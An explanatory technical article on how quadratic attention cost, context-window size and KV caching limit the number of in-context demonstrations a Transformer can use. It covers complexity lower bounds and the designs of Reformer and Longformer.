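# Quadratic attention cost and the number of in-context examples a Transformer can use

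## In-context examples and the size of the context window

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token is and adding one token to the end. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 English words per token, though the ratio varies between models and kinds of text.

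Almost all well-known language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A Transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each of which includes an operation called attention. For a given token, attention computes a score against every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends information from those earlier tokens in proportion to the weights. This lets the model's representation of a pronoun include information from a name hundreds of words back. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) defines the context window as the number of tokens a model can process in one pass. The prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and the model's answer have to share this window.

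The older way to fit a model to a particular task is fine-tuning. A developer collects thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how far a handful of examples in the prompt could replace all that. Each such example is a demonstration, or shot: an input together with its correct output. Here is a short prompt with three of them, adapted from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

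```
Translate into French.
the sea = la mer
the window = la fenêtre
the oyster = l'huître
the cheese =
```

When a prompt calls for the French translation of "the cheese", a capable model continues with "le fromage". Its weights don't change, so the next prompt starts from the same model. Learning a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues distinguished three settings: zero-shot, with an instruction and no demonstrations; one-shot, with one demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as the context window would hold.

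Demonstrations can make a large difference. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random symbols or spaces inserted between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". It got 8% of the words right with no demonstrations, 45% with one, and 67% with a hundred. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where accuracy rose from 64% with no demonstrations to 71% with 64 demonstrations.

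Researchers disagree about whether "learning" is the right word for what a model does with in-context examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model acquires a task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training, though they thought the scrambled-word tasks pointed to real learning, since such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. *Agentic Large Language Models* leans towards recognition, describing the examples as activating knowledge already stored in the weights. If examples only identify a known task, a few should be enough and a larger window would help little, but if the model works out something new from them, more should keep helping.

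### Windows from 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, about 1,400 words. OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and gave every size the same window. This was twice the window of the company's previous model, GPT-2, and four times that of Google's BERT, a 2018 model that many researchers fine-tuned.

For the next two years, hardly anyone trained on longer sequences. A survey table in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (2022) gives a training length of 2,048 tokens for GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, XGLM, OPT and BLOOM, the main openly available models of the time. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) adds PaLM, Google's largest model of 2022, to the list. Some of this uniformity came from copying GPT-3. At Meta, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) designed the OPT models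 to match it and reused most of its settings, including the test prompts.

Windows of several thousand tokens became common in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a window of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 had about 8,000, with a variant at 32,000, according to *Enhancing Zero-Shot Crypto Sentiment with Fine-tuned Language Model and Prompt Engineering* (2023). Other groups trained Llama 2 further on long texts, extending its window to 32,000 and then 80,000 tokens.

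Context windows soon reached hundreds of thousands of tokens. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of in-context learning on long prompts, lists 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It lists ten million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) gives up to one million. In 2026, leading models commonly have a window of a million tokens, nearly 500 times GPT-3's.

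Developers often train a model on shorter texts than it will later accept, so a single figure for the context window can mislead. LongICLBench lists the two lengths separately. InternLM2, an open Chinese model, was trained on at most 32,000 tokens at a time and accepts 200,000. Mamba, which replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it carries forward from token to token, has no upper limit, but its developers trained it on stretches of 2,000 tokens. A prompt can therefore fit in the window and still be longer than any text the model was trained on.

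### How many demonstrations fit

The number of demonstrations that fit in a context window is the window size minus the length of the longest test input, divided by the average length of a demonstration. *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning* (2023) calculates its limits from these quantities and the number of classes in the task. For SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the limit was 25 for a window of 1,024 tokens. The experiments used 16 because they went up in powers of two.

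*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi et al., 2024) reports the average length of a demonstration, including input, output and formatting, for several datasets. A demonstration takes 22.7 tokens in TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, and 167.9 in SAMSum, where the task is to summarise a chat between friends. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) gives 79.4 tokens for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short scene. An example takes about 61 tokens in Discovery, a part of LongICLBench where the model names the linking word or phrase that joins two sentences. The table divides three window sizes by these averages and leaves no room for the test item, so the number of examples that fit is slightly lower than shown.

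| Dataset | Tokens per demonstration | Fit in 2,048 | Fit in 128,000 | Fit in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 22.7 | 90 | 5,640 | 44,100 |
| Discovery | 61 | 33 | 2,100 | 16,400 |
| HellaSwag | 79.4 | 25 | 1,610 | 12,600 |
| SAMSum | 167.9 | 12 | 762 | 5,960 |

The first column of results can be checked against *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for using more demonstrations than one window holds. For each dataset, the paper reports the largest number of demonstrations that fit in a 2,048-token window. For HellaSwag it was 24, one below the estimate. For TREC it was 116, where the division gives 90, presumably because the paper's template was terser, so wording alone can change the count by about a quarter. The other tasks ranged from 108 for WebQuestions, which has short factual questions, down to 6 for BoolQ, where every yes-or-no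 question comes with a passage.

The right-hand side of the table shows that, for short classification tasks, large context windows can now hold more examples than are available. The whole TREC training set has 5,452 questions, or roughly 124,000 tokens, so it fits in a 128,000-token window, and a million-token window has room for eight times as many questions. Datasets with longer examples can still exceed the window. SAMSum's 14,732 training dialogues come to about 2.5 million tokens, so a million-token prompt holds two fifths of them.

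The old limit hurt most on tasks with many possible answers. Discovery has 174 classes, one for each linking word or phrase. At 61 tokens per example, one example of each class takes about 10,600 tokens, five times GPT-3's window. A 2,048-token prompt would hold 33 examples, so at least 141 of the 174 answers would be missing. BANKING77, a set of customer messages to a bank in 77 categories, needs 2,156 tokens for one 28-token message per category, slightly more than the window. Li and colleagues use one to five examples per class in LongICLBench, so their Discovery prompts range from 10,000 to about 50,000 tokens. In 2022, when ordinary models could not take such long prompts, Ratner and colleagues likewise wrote that the cap on examples hurts most on tasks with long or highly diverse inputs and outputs.

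### Where researchers stopped, and the reasons they gave

Brown and colleagues said that a window of 2,048 tokens typically fits 10 to 100 examples, and the number they used varied with the length of the material. They used 5 examples for QuAC, where each is a dialogue about a passage, 16 for the reading test SQuAD 2.0, 64 for translation and 100 for the short science questions of OpenBookQA. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, scores were still rising at 32 examples per task, where they stopped because further examples "will not reliably fit into our context". They found larger numbers "usually but not always better", and where the data allowed, they tried several values and kept the best.

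Later work often used far fewer demonstrations than would fit in the context window. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives 5 to 32 as the typical range. Hao and colleagues note that the PaLM team generally used five, and Li and colleagues, who built the long-window model EvaLM, put the usual maximum at about 32. A 2,048-token window has room for 90 TREC questions, so window size cannot explain why papers used only 5 or 32 demonstrations on short tasks. Part of the reason seems to be that later papers followed GPT-3's test procedure by convention.

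Papers from 2022 and 2023 attribute the limit to two obstacles. The first is that attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs an extra signal to mark each token's position. Many models of that period learned a vector for each position up to a fixed maximum and had none for tokens past that maximum, which Ratner and colleagues call a hard restriction. Models that encode relative distance instead can run past their training length, but they get worse as they do. The second obstacle is that the computation in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Hao and colleagues and Cai and colleagues cite both obstacles. Ratner and colleagues attribute the size of the window itself to the second, which seems the better account, because developers choose the number of positions before training and the growth in computation is a strong reason to choose a small number. GPT-3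 already reduced this computation at 2,048 tokens by alternating layers of ordinary attention with layers that used a banded pattern, in which each token draws only on its neighbours.

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) points to the length limit, but also argues that models, especially small ones, have trouble using a long mixture of random examples from many classes. If that is right, a bigger window alone would not have helped.

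Experiments have also continued to use few demonstrations even as context windows have grown. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tests models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 on AG News, a set of news items in four topics, and stops at eight demonstrations, citing the context window and the price of running the models. The window is very unlikely to have been the limit, since Hao and colleagues fitted 23 AG News items into 2,048 tokens and these models accept far more. Price is a more plausible reason, because providers charge by the token and the experimenter pays for every demonstration again with each test question unless the provider stores the processed prompt.

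It is unclear what limited the number of examples. A fixed number of positions, the compute attention requires, the price of a query and the habit of using 32 examples would each have led to the same small prompts. Which one was responsible matters because the many redesigns of attention since 2019 address only the compute.

Models with more efficient attention can fit more in-context examples, but they may not make good use of them. These models save computation by dropping some of the links between tokens or by compressing earlier text, and an example can only help if its content reaches the test question. Adding examples doesn't always help with ordinary attention either. *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024) points out that accuracy generally rose with every added example in studies with windows of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, but that exceptions appeared once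 windows grew. In one set of tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on more than half of the benchmarks with fewer examples than the largest number tried. A fair test of a more efficient design therefore has to compare it with full attention on the same task and with the same examples, at several prompt lengths.

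## Why attention cost grows with the square of prompt length

An attention layer compares about half a million pairs of tokens in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about two million in a prompt of 2,000, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. How much this limits the number of in-context examples depends on the length of the prompt and on whether computation for one test question can be reused for the next.

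### The steps inside an attention layer

A token enters a layer as a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. The width is 12,288 in GPT-3 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The layer multiplies the list by each of three weight matrices to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each token counts, and the values hold the information that the layer combines.

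For token i, and for every token j up to and including i, the layer then computes:

```
score(i, j)  = (query_i · key_j) / √w
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over l of exp(score(i, l))
output(i)    = sum over j of weight(i, j) × value_j
```

The first line multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the square root of w, the length of each list, keeps the scores from growing as the lists get longer. The second line, called the softmax, turns the scores into weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third line multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

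Scoring one pair takes d multiplications, and blending takes another d. There are n² pairs for n tokens, or about half that if the software skips the pairs in which j comes after i. The total is between n²d and 2n²d multiplications, so the running time is of order n²d. Splitting the width into several heads, each with its own scores, does not change the count. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads of width 128, which add up to its full width of 4,096.

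Memory also grows with the square of prompt length if the software stores all the attention scores. At 100,000 tokens, one head in one layer has ten billion scores, which take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Yet the operation reads and writes only about n times d numbers. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that one might therefore hope to compute the output without making all n² comparisons.

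### How much of the computation is quadratic

A Transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In GPT-3, it expands the token's d numbers to 4d numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to d numbers, which takes 8d² multiplications. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, along with a fourth that mixes the output of the heads, add 4d². The total for a prompt of n tokens is 12nd², which grows in proportion to n. Scoring and blending take n²d multiplications, which equals this total when n reaches 12d, or about 147,000 tokens for GPT-3.

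At GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, the quadratic steps, scoring and blending, take about 1.4% as many multiplications as everything else. This counts against Ratner and colleagues' explanation of short windows, which seemed the better one in the previous section. The multiplication count understates attention's share of the running time, because a graphics processor (GPU) multiplies large matrices at close to full speed but loses time moving n² scores in and out of memory. Even so, the growth in arithmetic cannot have been the whole reason for stopping at 2,048.

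In narrower models, scoring and blending overtake the rest of the computation at shorter prompt lengths. Llama-3.1-8B does about 13d² multiplications per token outside scoring and blending, so scoring and blending match the rest at 13 times 4,096, or about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, they would take 19 times as many multiplications as everything else in a model of this shape. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) calls full attention prohibitively expensive above that length.

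### What demonstrations cost with and without a cache

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt, and in decoding it produces the answer one token at a time. A prompt with k demonstrations of m tokens each has n = km tokens. For example, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, fitted about 1,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, a set of user requests sorted by intent, into 30,000 tokens, or about 30 tokens each. Computing the attention scores and weighted sums in prefill takes about n²d = k²m²d multiplications per layer, where d is the vector dimension, so doubling k quadruples the number of multiplications.

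A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so software can store them in a KV cache after the first prefill and reuse them for every test question. Each token of a new question then needs scores against the n stored keys, which takes computation proportional to n.

The table gives the number of multiplications, in trillions, for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 tokens per demonstration and a 30-token test question. The figures exclude small items such as the softmax.

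| Demonstrations | Prompt tokens | Prefill: scoring and blending | Prefill: everything else | Prefill: total | One question, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15,000 | 29 | 105 | 134 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 118 | 209 | 327 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 60,000 | 472 | 419 | 891 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 120,000 | 1,887 | 838 | 2,725 | 1.15 |

Each time the prompt doubles in length, the computation for scoring and blending quadruples, but the computation in the rest of the model only doubles. The total therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 at the first doubling and 3.1 at the last. The computation for a cached question, shown in the last column, grows more slowly still, by a factor of about 3.5 from 500 to 4,000 demonstrations.

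If an experimenter asks a model 1,000 test questions with 4,000 demonstrations in the prompt, a model without a cache repeats the prefill for each question and does about 2.7 million trillion multiplications. With a cache, it does the prefill once and then 1.15 trillion multiplications per question. The total is about 3,900 trillion, or about 1/700 as many. The model therefore does the quadratic part of the computation only once for a fixed set of demonstrations, however many questions follow. Xiao and colleagues found that a cached question can take little longer than one put to a fine-tuned model with no demonstrations. Haverbeck and colleagues note that the queries after the prefill often take up most of the running time on long inputs, since a GPU can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but must generate an answer token by token.

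The saving disappears when the demonstrations change from one question to the next. Many systems look up the stored examples most similar to each question, so the model has to process a new prompt every time. Xiao and colleagues describe this as taking orders of magnitude more computation than running a fine-tuned model without demonstrations.

The cache also takes up memory. For every token, Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for each of 8 sets of heads in each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number. That is 131,072 bytes, or 0.125 MiB, the figure Xiao and colleagues report. They give the cache size as 3.7 GB for 30,000 tokens of demonstrations and 11.1 GB for 90,000. When they fine-tuned the same model with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, they had to store only 0.01 GB per task. A cache for a million tokens would take about 131 GB, more than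 the 80 GB on the GPU they used for their longer prompts.

Almost all the quadratic work in prefill is attention between different demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations of 30 tokens each, only about one token pair in a thousand lies within a single demonstration. The work of comparing the test question with the demonstrations grows only linearly with their number, k. Any attempt to reduce the computation for many examples therefore faces a central question: how much does accuracy depend on the 99.9% of pairs that span two demonstrations?

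### FlashAttention and grouped-query attention

Two changes to full attention made long prompts far more practical without reducing the n² comparisons. The first is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, much faster memory on the chip. Standard software wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to apply the softmax, then wrote out the weights and read them back to combine the values.

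FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast memory and finishes each block there. The softmax makes this difficult because its denominator sums over a whole row, and a block holds only part of one. For each query, FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score so far, a running sum of the weighted values and a running sum of the weights, with both sums scaled by that largest score. When a block contains a larger score, it rescales the two sums. Dividing the sum of weighted values by the sum of weights at the end gives the same output as standard attention, apart from rounding.

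FlashAttention never writes the full table of attention scores to main memory, so the memory it needs grows with the prompt length n instead of n². Its running time still grows with n² because it computes every score. In Dao and colleagues' test on a medium-sized GPT-2 with sequences of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention did about 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved about a ninth as much data and finished in less than a fifth of the time. At that length, most of standard attention's running time came from moving data.

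Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023, reduces the size of the KV cache by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original Transformer, every head has its own set. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 sets, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would be with one set per head. With 32 sets, Xiao and colleagues' 90,000 tokens would take about 44 GB instead of 11 GB.

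Grouped-query attention leaves the number of scores unchanged, because each of the 32 query heads still scores every earlier token. It speeds up decoding by shrinking the cache, which the processor has to read in full for each new token. Xiao and colleagues name it as a major reason why inference with cached demonstrations came so much closer to a fine-tuned model's speed on Llama-3.1-8B than on the older Llama-2-7B, which doesn't use grouped-query attention.

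### Other reasons for short windows

Memory during training probably mattered more than arithmetic in 2020. To adjust the weights, training software works backward through the layers, and the standard method keeps the scores from the forward pass until then. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each. If every layer had stored a full table of scores at 2,048 tokens, the scores for one training sequence would have taken 77 GB, while the V100 GPUs that OpenAI used had at most 32 GB each. A window of 4,096 would have taken 309 GB. Developers can discard the scores and recompute them on the way back, which takes extra time. GPT-3's alternating layers of banded attention avoided part of the memory problem, and FlashAttention later removed it.

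The fixed set of learned position vectors in models such as GPT-3 and OPT was a second obstacle to longer context windows. Training adjusts the vector for position 5,000 only when a training sequence is at least that long, so a longer window required longer training sequences, which took more memory. The vectors themselves add little to the model's size. At GPT-3's width, 2,048 of them contain 25 million weights, about 0.014% of the model.

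Long text was also scarce. C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers assembled to train language models, has about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, an average of roughly 430 tokens per document. Developers fill longer sequences by joining unrelated documents, but text from one document rarely helps a model predict tokens in the next. Training on longer sequences therefore takes more computation and gives the model few useful long-range connections to learn from.

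The position limit was the easiest to remove. Llama and many later open models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score of two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and no table of position vectors limits the prompt's length. These models still get worse past their training length, because longer prompts produce angles that did not occur in training.

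In 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed position interpolation, which rescales the positions in a long prompt to fit the range that the model already handles. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the method divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000. Neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a position apart, and at most about 1,000 steps of further training adapt the weights to the finer spacing. Chen and colleagues extended the first Llama models to 32,768 tokens this way. The company Together used the method to make the 32,000-token version of Llama-2-7B that Xiao and colleagues tested.

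Later versions treat fast and slow rotations differently. The fast ones mark the order of nearby words, so squeezing them is harmful, while the slow ones mark position in the whole text. YaRN, one such method, extended Llama 2's context to 128,000 tokens later in 2023. In 2024, Meta combined a similar rescaling with further training on long text to extend the context from 8,000 tokens in Llama 3 to 128,000 in Llama 3.1.

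None of this reduced the computation attention requires. A prompt of 32,768 tokens has 256 times as many token pairs as one of 2,048, and the extended models still computed attention for all of them. Once developers could lengthen windows without training from scratch, they did so by a factor of sixteen or more despite the extra computation, which suggests that the quadratic growth in computation was only one of several things that had kept windows at 2,048 tokens.

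### Proofs that the square is hard to avoid

Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could compute attention much faster than checking all pairs, in "truly subquadratic" time, meaning n to the power 2 − δ for some fixed δ above zero. Nobody can prove outright that this is impossible. The known results show only that such an algorithm would also give a fast algorithm for some other problem that researchers have long failed to speed up.

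The other problem is usually orthogonal vectors. Given two sets of n lists of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some list in the first set and some list in the second have no position where both have a one. The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is that no truly subquadratic algorithm can do this when the length of the lists is a large enough multiple of log n.

A simplified argument shows how attention solves the problem. Make the second set the keys, each with value 1. Make the first set the queries, after multiplying each by −4 ln n. An orthogonal pair then scores 0, and its exponential is 1. Any other pair scores −4 ln n or less, so its exponential is at most 1/n⁴. Add one extra key, with value 0, that scores −2 ln n against every query and so has an exponential of 1/n². If a query has an orthogonal partner, its output is close to 1. If it has none, the n ordinary keys contribute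 at most 1/n³ in total against 1/n² from the extra key, and the output is at most 1/n. Reading the n outputs answers the question, and it would do so even if each were off by a third. (The division by √w does not matter, because one can scale the queries up to cancel it.)

Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde published the first bounds of this type in 2022, for exact and approximate attention. According to Huang and Chen's *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), these bounds require the width of the queries and keys to grow faster than log n. According to Haverbeck and colleagues, they also require large entries in the queries and keys, and they rule out fast algorithms only for extremely small additive errors.

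In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found a sharp threshold in the size of the query and key entries, for widths proportional to log n. If the largest entry is of order √(log n), no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/n^C for some constant C. If the entries are of a smaller order, an algorithm can compute attention in time close to n with a tiny error. Small entries keep the scores small, and the exponential of a small score s is close to a short polynomial, such as 1 + s + s²/2. In a polynomial the query and key parts separate, so the program can add up the key parts once for the whole prompt and reuse the totals for every query. Linear attention relies on the same separation, but its fixed-size memory is a limitation in tests with many examples.

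This exception is of limited use for in-context examples. With entries no larger than B, the scores in Alman and Song's setting lie between −B² and B², so no token can have a weight above exp(2B²)/n. When B grows more slowly than √(log n), that bound shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows, so attention cannot concentrate on one demonstration. If all other tokens in a 30,000-token prompt score equally, one token needs a score about 10.3 higher to get half the weight. A task that depends on finding the two or three most similar examples needs gaps of about that size.

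Haverbeck and colleagues also noticed that the 2023 bound excludes little. Since C could be large, the bound still allows a linear-time algorithm with an error of 1/n¹⁰⁰, which nobody could tell from exact attention. In September 2026, they proved a stronger bound for the same width and entry size, assuming a hypothesis discussed below. When values are between 0 and 1, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than one half, which an algorithm can already guarantee by ignoring its input and always outputting one half. The theorem extends to cached prompts. Even after long preprocessing of the KV cache, no algorithm can process each later token in time much less than proportional to n and still guarantee a useful error on all inputs.

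The other way to avoid quadratic cost is to use narrow heads. Huang and Chen give an algorithm for any fixed width w whose running time grows with exponent 2 − 2/(⌊w/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊w/2⌋ is half the width rounded down. The running time is nearly linear for widths 2 and 3 and grows as n to the power 4/3 for widths 4 and 5. For the heads of width 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is about 1.97, which would save a factor of about 1.5 on a million tokens. The overheads that the formula leaves out would very likely cancel that saving.

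### The hypothesis behind the proofs after October 2026

Most of these papers state their results under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). The k-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to N variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with at most k variables. SETH is the conjecture that, as k grows, no algorithm does appreciably better than trying all 2^N assignments. k-SAT can be reduced to the orthogonal vectors problem by splitting the variables into two halves and listing all 2^(N/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per condition, 0 if the setting satisfies the condition and 1 if it does not. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy every condition, so a truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would refute SETH.

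SETH is false. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that solve k-SAT, for any fixed k, in 2^O(N log log N / √(log N)) steps. That exponent grows more slowly than N, so the algorithms refute both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). By 28 November there was a simpler refutation of ETH (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

The attention bounds lose one of their justifications but are not disproved. As Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of these hypotheses does not make their consequences false. Huang and Chen note that although Alman and Song stated their bound under SETH, their proof passes through orthogonal vectors, so the bound holds directly under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Haverbeck and colleagues also state their stronger theorem under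 SETH. They build on Alman and Song's proof and start from the same theorem about finding close pairs of vectors, so their result probably holds under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis too.

The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis was still open in November 2026, according to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). For lists of length c log n, the best known algorithm takes time n to the power 2 − 1/O(log c), so its advantage over checking all pairs shrinks as the lists get longer. Chukhin also proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates to solve the problem when the lists are somewhat longer than log n. This is evidence for the hypothesis, but such circuits are far weaker than a general computer.

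The hypothesis is less well supported than it was a year ago. A reduction from SETH used to support it, and a similar conjecture, that finding three numbers with sum zero takes quadratic time, was also refuted in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold, slightly weakened, under an older assumption from 1990. That assumption cannot replace SETH here because it rules out only SAT algorithms much faster than the new ones. A truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a slower SAT algorithm, which the assumption allows.

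Even if the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis were refuted, attention might not become faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its k-SAT algorithm amounts to trying every choice on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. An algorithm that refuted the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis could likewise speed up attention only for prompts far longer than any model will process.

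The bounds rule out only guarantees that hold for every possible input, and Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that a fast approximation has to exploit structure in the particular data. Prompts full of demonstrations have plenty of structure because the examples share a format, many are near-duplicates, and a question may depend on only a few of them. A developer can also train a model from the start with an operation that needs less computation than full attention. Approximation error then no longer matters, and the model is judged by how well it does the task.

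## How Reformer and Longformer cut the cost, and what they were tested on

Reformer and Longformer, two Transformer variants from 2020, skip attention between most pairs of tokens. Reformer keeps pairs with similar vectors, wherever they are in the text. Longformer keeps pairs that are close together and lets a few tokens connect to all the others. This difference matters for prompts with many demonstrations, because the most useful one may be thousands of tokens before the test item.

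### Reformer

The softmax gives most of its weight to the largest scores. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, in *Reformer* (2020), reasoned that in a text of 64,000 tokens a query might need only the 32 or 64 keys closest to it. The difficulty is finding those keys without scoring all 64,000. Reformer uses locality-sensitive hashing, a method of dividing vectors into buckets so that vectors pointing in similar directions usually land in the same bucket. An attention layer works as follows:

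1. The layer computes one vector per token to serve as both query and key, where an ordinary layer computes two. The key is the query scaled to length one. A token's query and key therefore always share a bucket.
2. It multiplies each vector by a random matrix with b/2 columns, where b is the number of buckets. It then lists the b/2 results, followed by the same numbers with their signs reversed, and the position of the largest number is the token's bucket. With four buckets, results of 0.3 and −1.2 give the list 0.3, −1.2, −0.3, 1.2, so the token goes into bucket four.
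3. It sorts the tokens by bucket and, within each bucket, by their place in the text.
4. It cuts the sorted list into equal chunks, each twice the size of an average bucket, and scores every token against its own chunk and the chunk before. It then discards pairs from different buckets and pairs in which the key comes later in the text. A token may attend to itself only if it has nothing else to attend to, since its score with itself would nearly always be the highest.
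5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random matrices and combines the results, correcting for pairs that met more than once. Two similar vectors can fall on either side of a bucket boundary, and each extra round gives them another chance to meet.

Kitaev and colleagues typically used chunks of 128 tokens, so each token is compared with at most 256 tokens in a round and 2,048 in eight rounds. Because this limit doesn't depend on the text's length, n, the number of compared pairs grows in proportion to n. Sorting the tokens brings the total cost to order n log n.

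Standard attention software scores each token against all n tokens, so by this count eight rounds of hashing save computation only when the text is longer than about 2,048 tokens. *Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) finds the same threshold in Reformer's published speed measurements. GPT-3's entire context window is also 2,048 tokens.

Hashing also takes computation. With chunks of 128 tokens, a 65,536-token sequence needs 1,024 buckets and a random matrix with 512 columns. Multiplying a token's vector by one column takes as much arithmetic as computing one attention score, so hashing a token would take twice as much arithmetic as comparing it with 256 others. Software can avoid this by combining two small hashes into one bucket number.

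Kitaev and colleagues also attacked the memory that training takes up. Training normally stores the output of every layer for the backward pass. Reformer carries two vectors per token, x₁ and x₂, through each layer:

```
y₁ = x₁ + Attention(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + FeedForward(y₁)
```

The software can run such a layer in reverse, recovering x₂ as y₂ − FeedForward(y₁) and then x₁ as y₁ − Attention(x₂). It therefore stores only the last layer's output and rebuilds the others one at a time. This does not help when a model only processes a prompt, because there is no backward pass.

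### What Reformer could do

One test resembles looking something up in a prompt. Kitaev and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of 511 symbols drawn from a set of 127, with each sequence followed by a copy of itself. To predict the copy, a model has to look back about 512 positions.

A model trained with four rounds of hashing predicted 99.9% of the symbols correctly. A model trained with one round scored 77.9%, which rose to 99.9% with eight rounds at test time. A model trained with full attention scored 100%, and still scored 94.8% when switched to eight rounds of hashing without retraining. Models trained with hashing scored 0.8% when switched to full attention, which is what guessing among 127 symbols would give.

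Reformer's longest inputs were passages of 65,536 tokens from enwik8, a 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia. Each token was a single character, so a passage held about as much text as 16,000 ordinary tokens. A 12-layer Reformer reached 1.05 bits per character, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. Kitaev and colleagues had no full-attention model of that size for comparison, because such models were too slow and took too much memory. Their direct comparisons used three-layer models. On images of about 12,000 tokens, eight rounds of hashing nearly matched full attention. They left hashing out for translation because every test sentence was shorter than one chunk.

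### Longformer

*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) limits each token's attention to a fixed window of w tokens, half on each side, so n tokens need n × w scores instead of n². With the window of 512 used for the main models, a document of 4,096 tokens needs about 2.1 million scores per head, an eighth of the 16.8 million that full attention needs.

Information from outside a token's window has to pass from token to token through the layers. With a window of w in each of L layers, a token in the top layer can receive information from a span L × w tokens wide. In the smaller Longformer, which has 12 layers, that span reaches at most 3,072 tokens on either side. Windows alone therefore cannot connect the two ends of a 4,096-token document.

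Longformer extends its window attention in two ways. The first is dilation, in which the window skips tokens at regular intervals. With a step of d, the view widens to L × d × w without extra computation, but each layer misses the tokens in between. The second is global attention, which links a few chosen tokens to every token in both directions. Each global token adds about 2n scores, so the total still grows in proportion to n. For question answering, Beltagy and colleagues made all the question tokens global. For classification, they chose the special token at the start of the text, which the model uses to predict the class.

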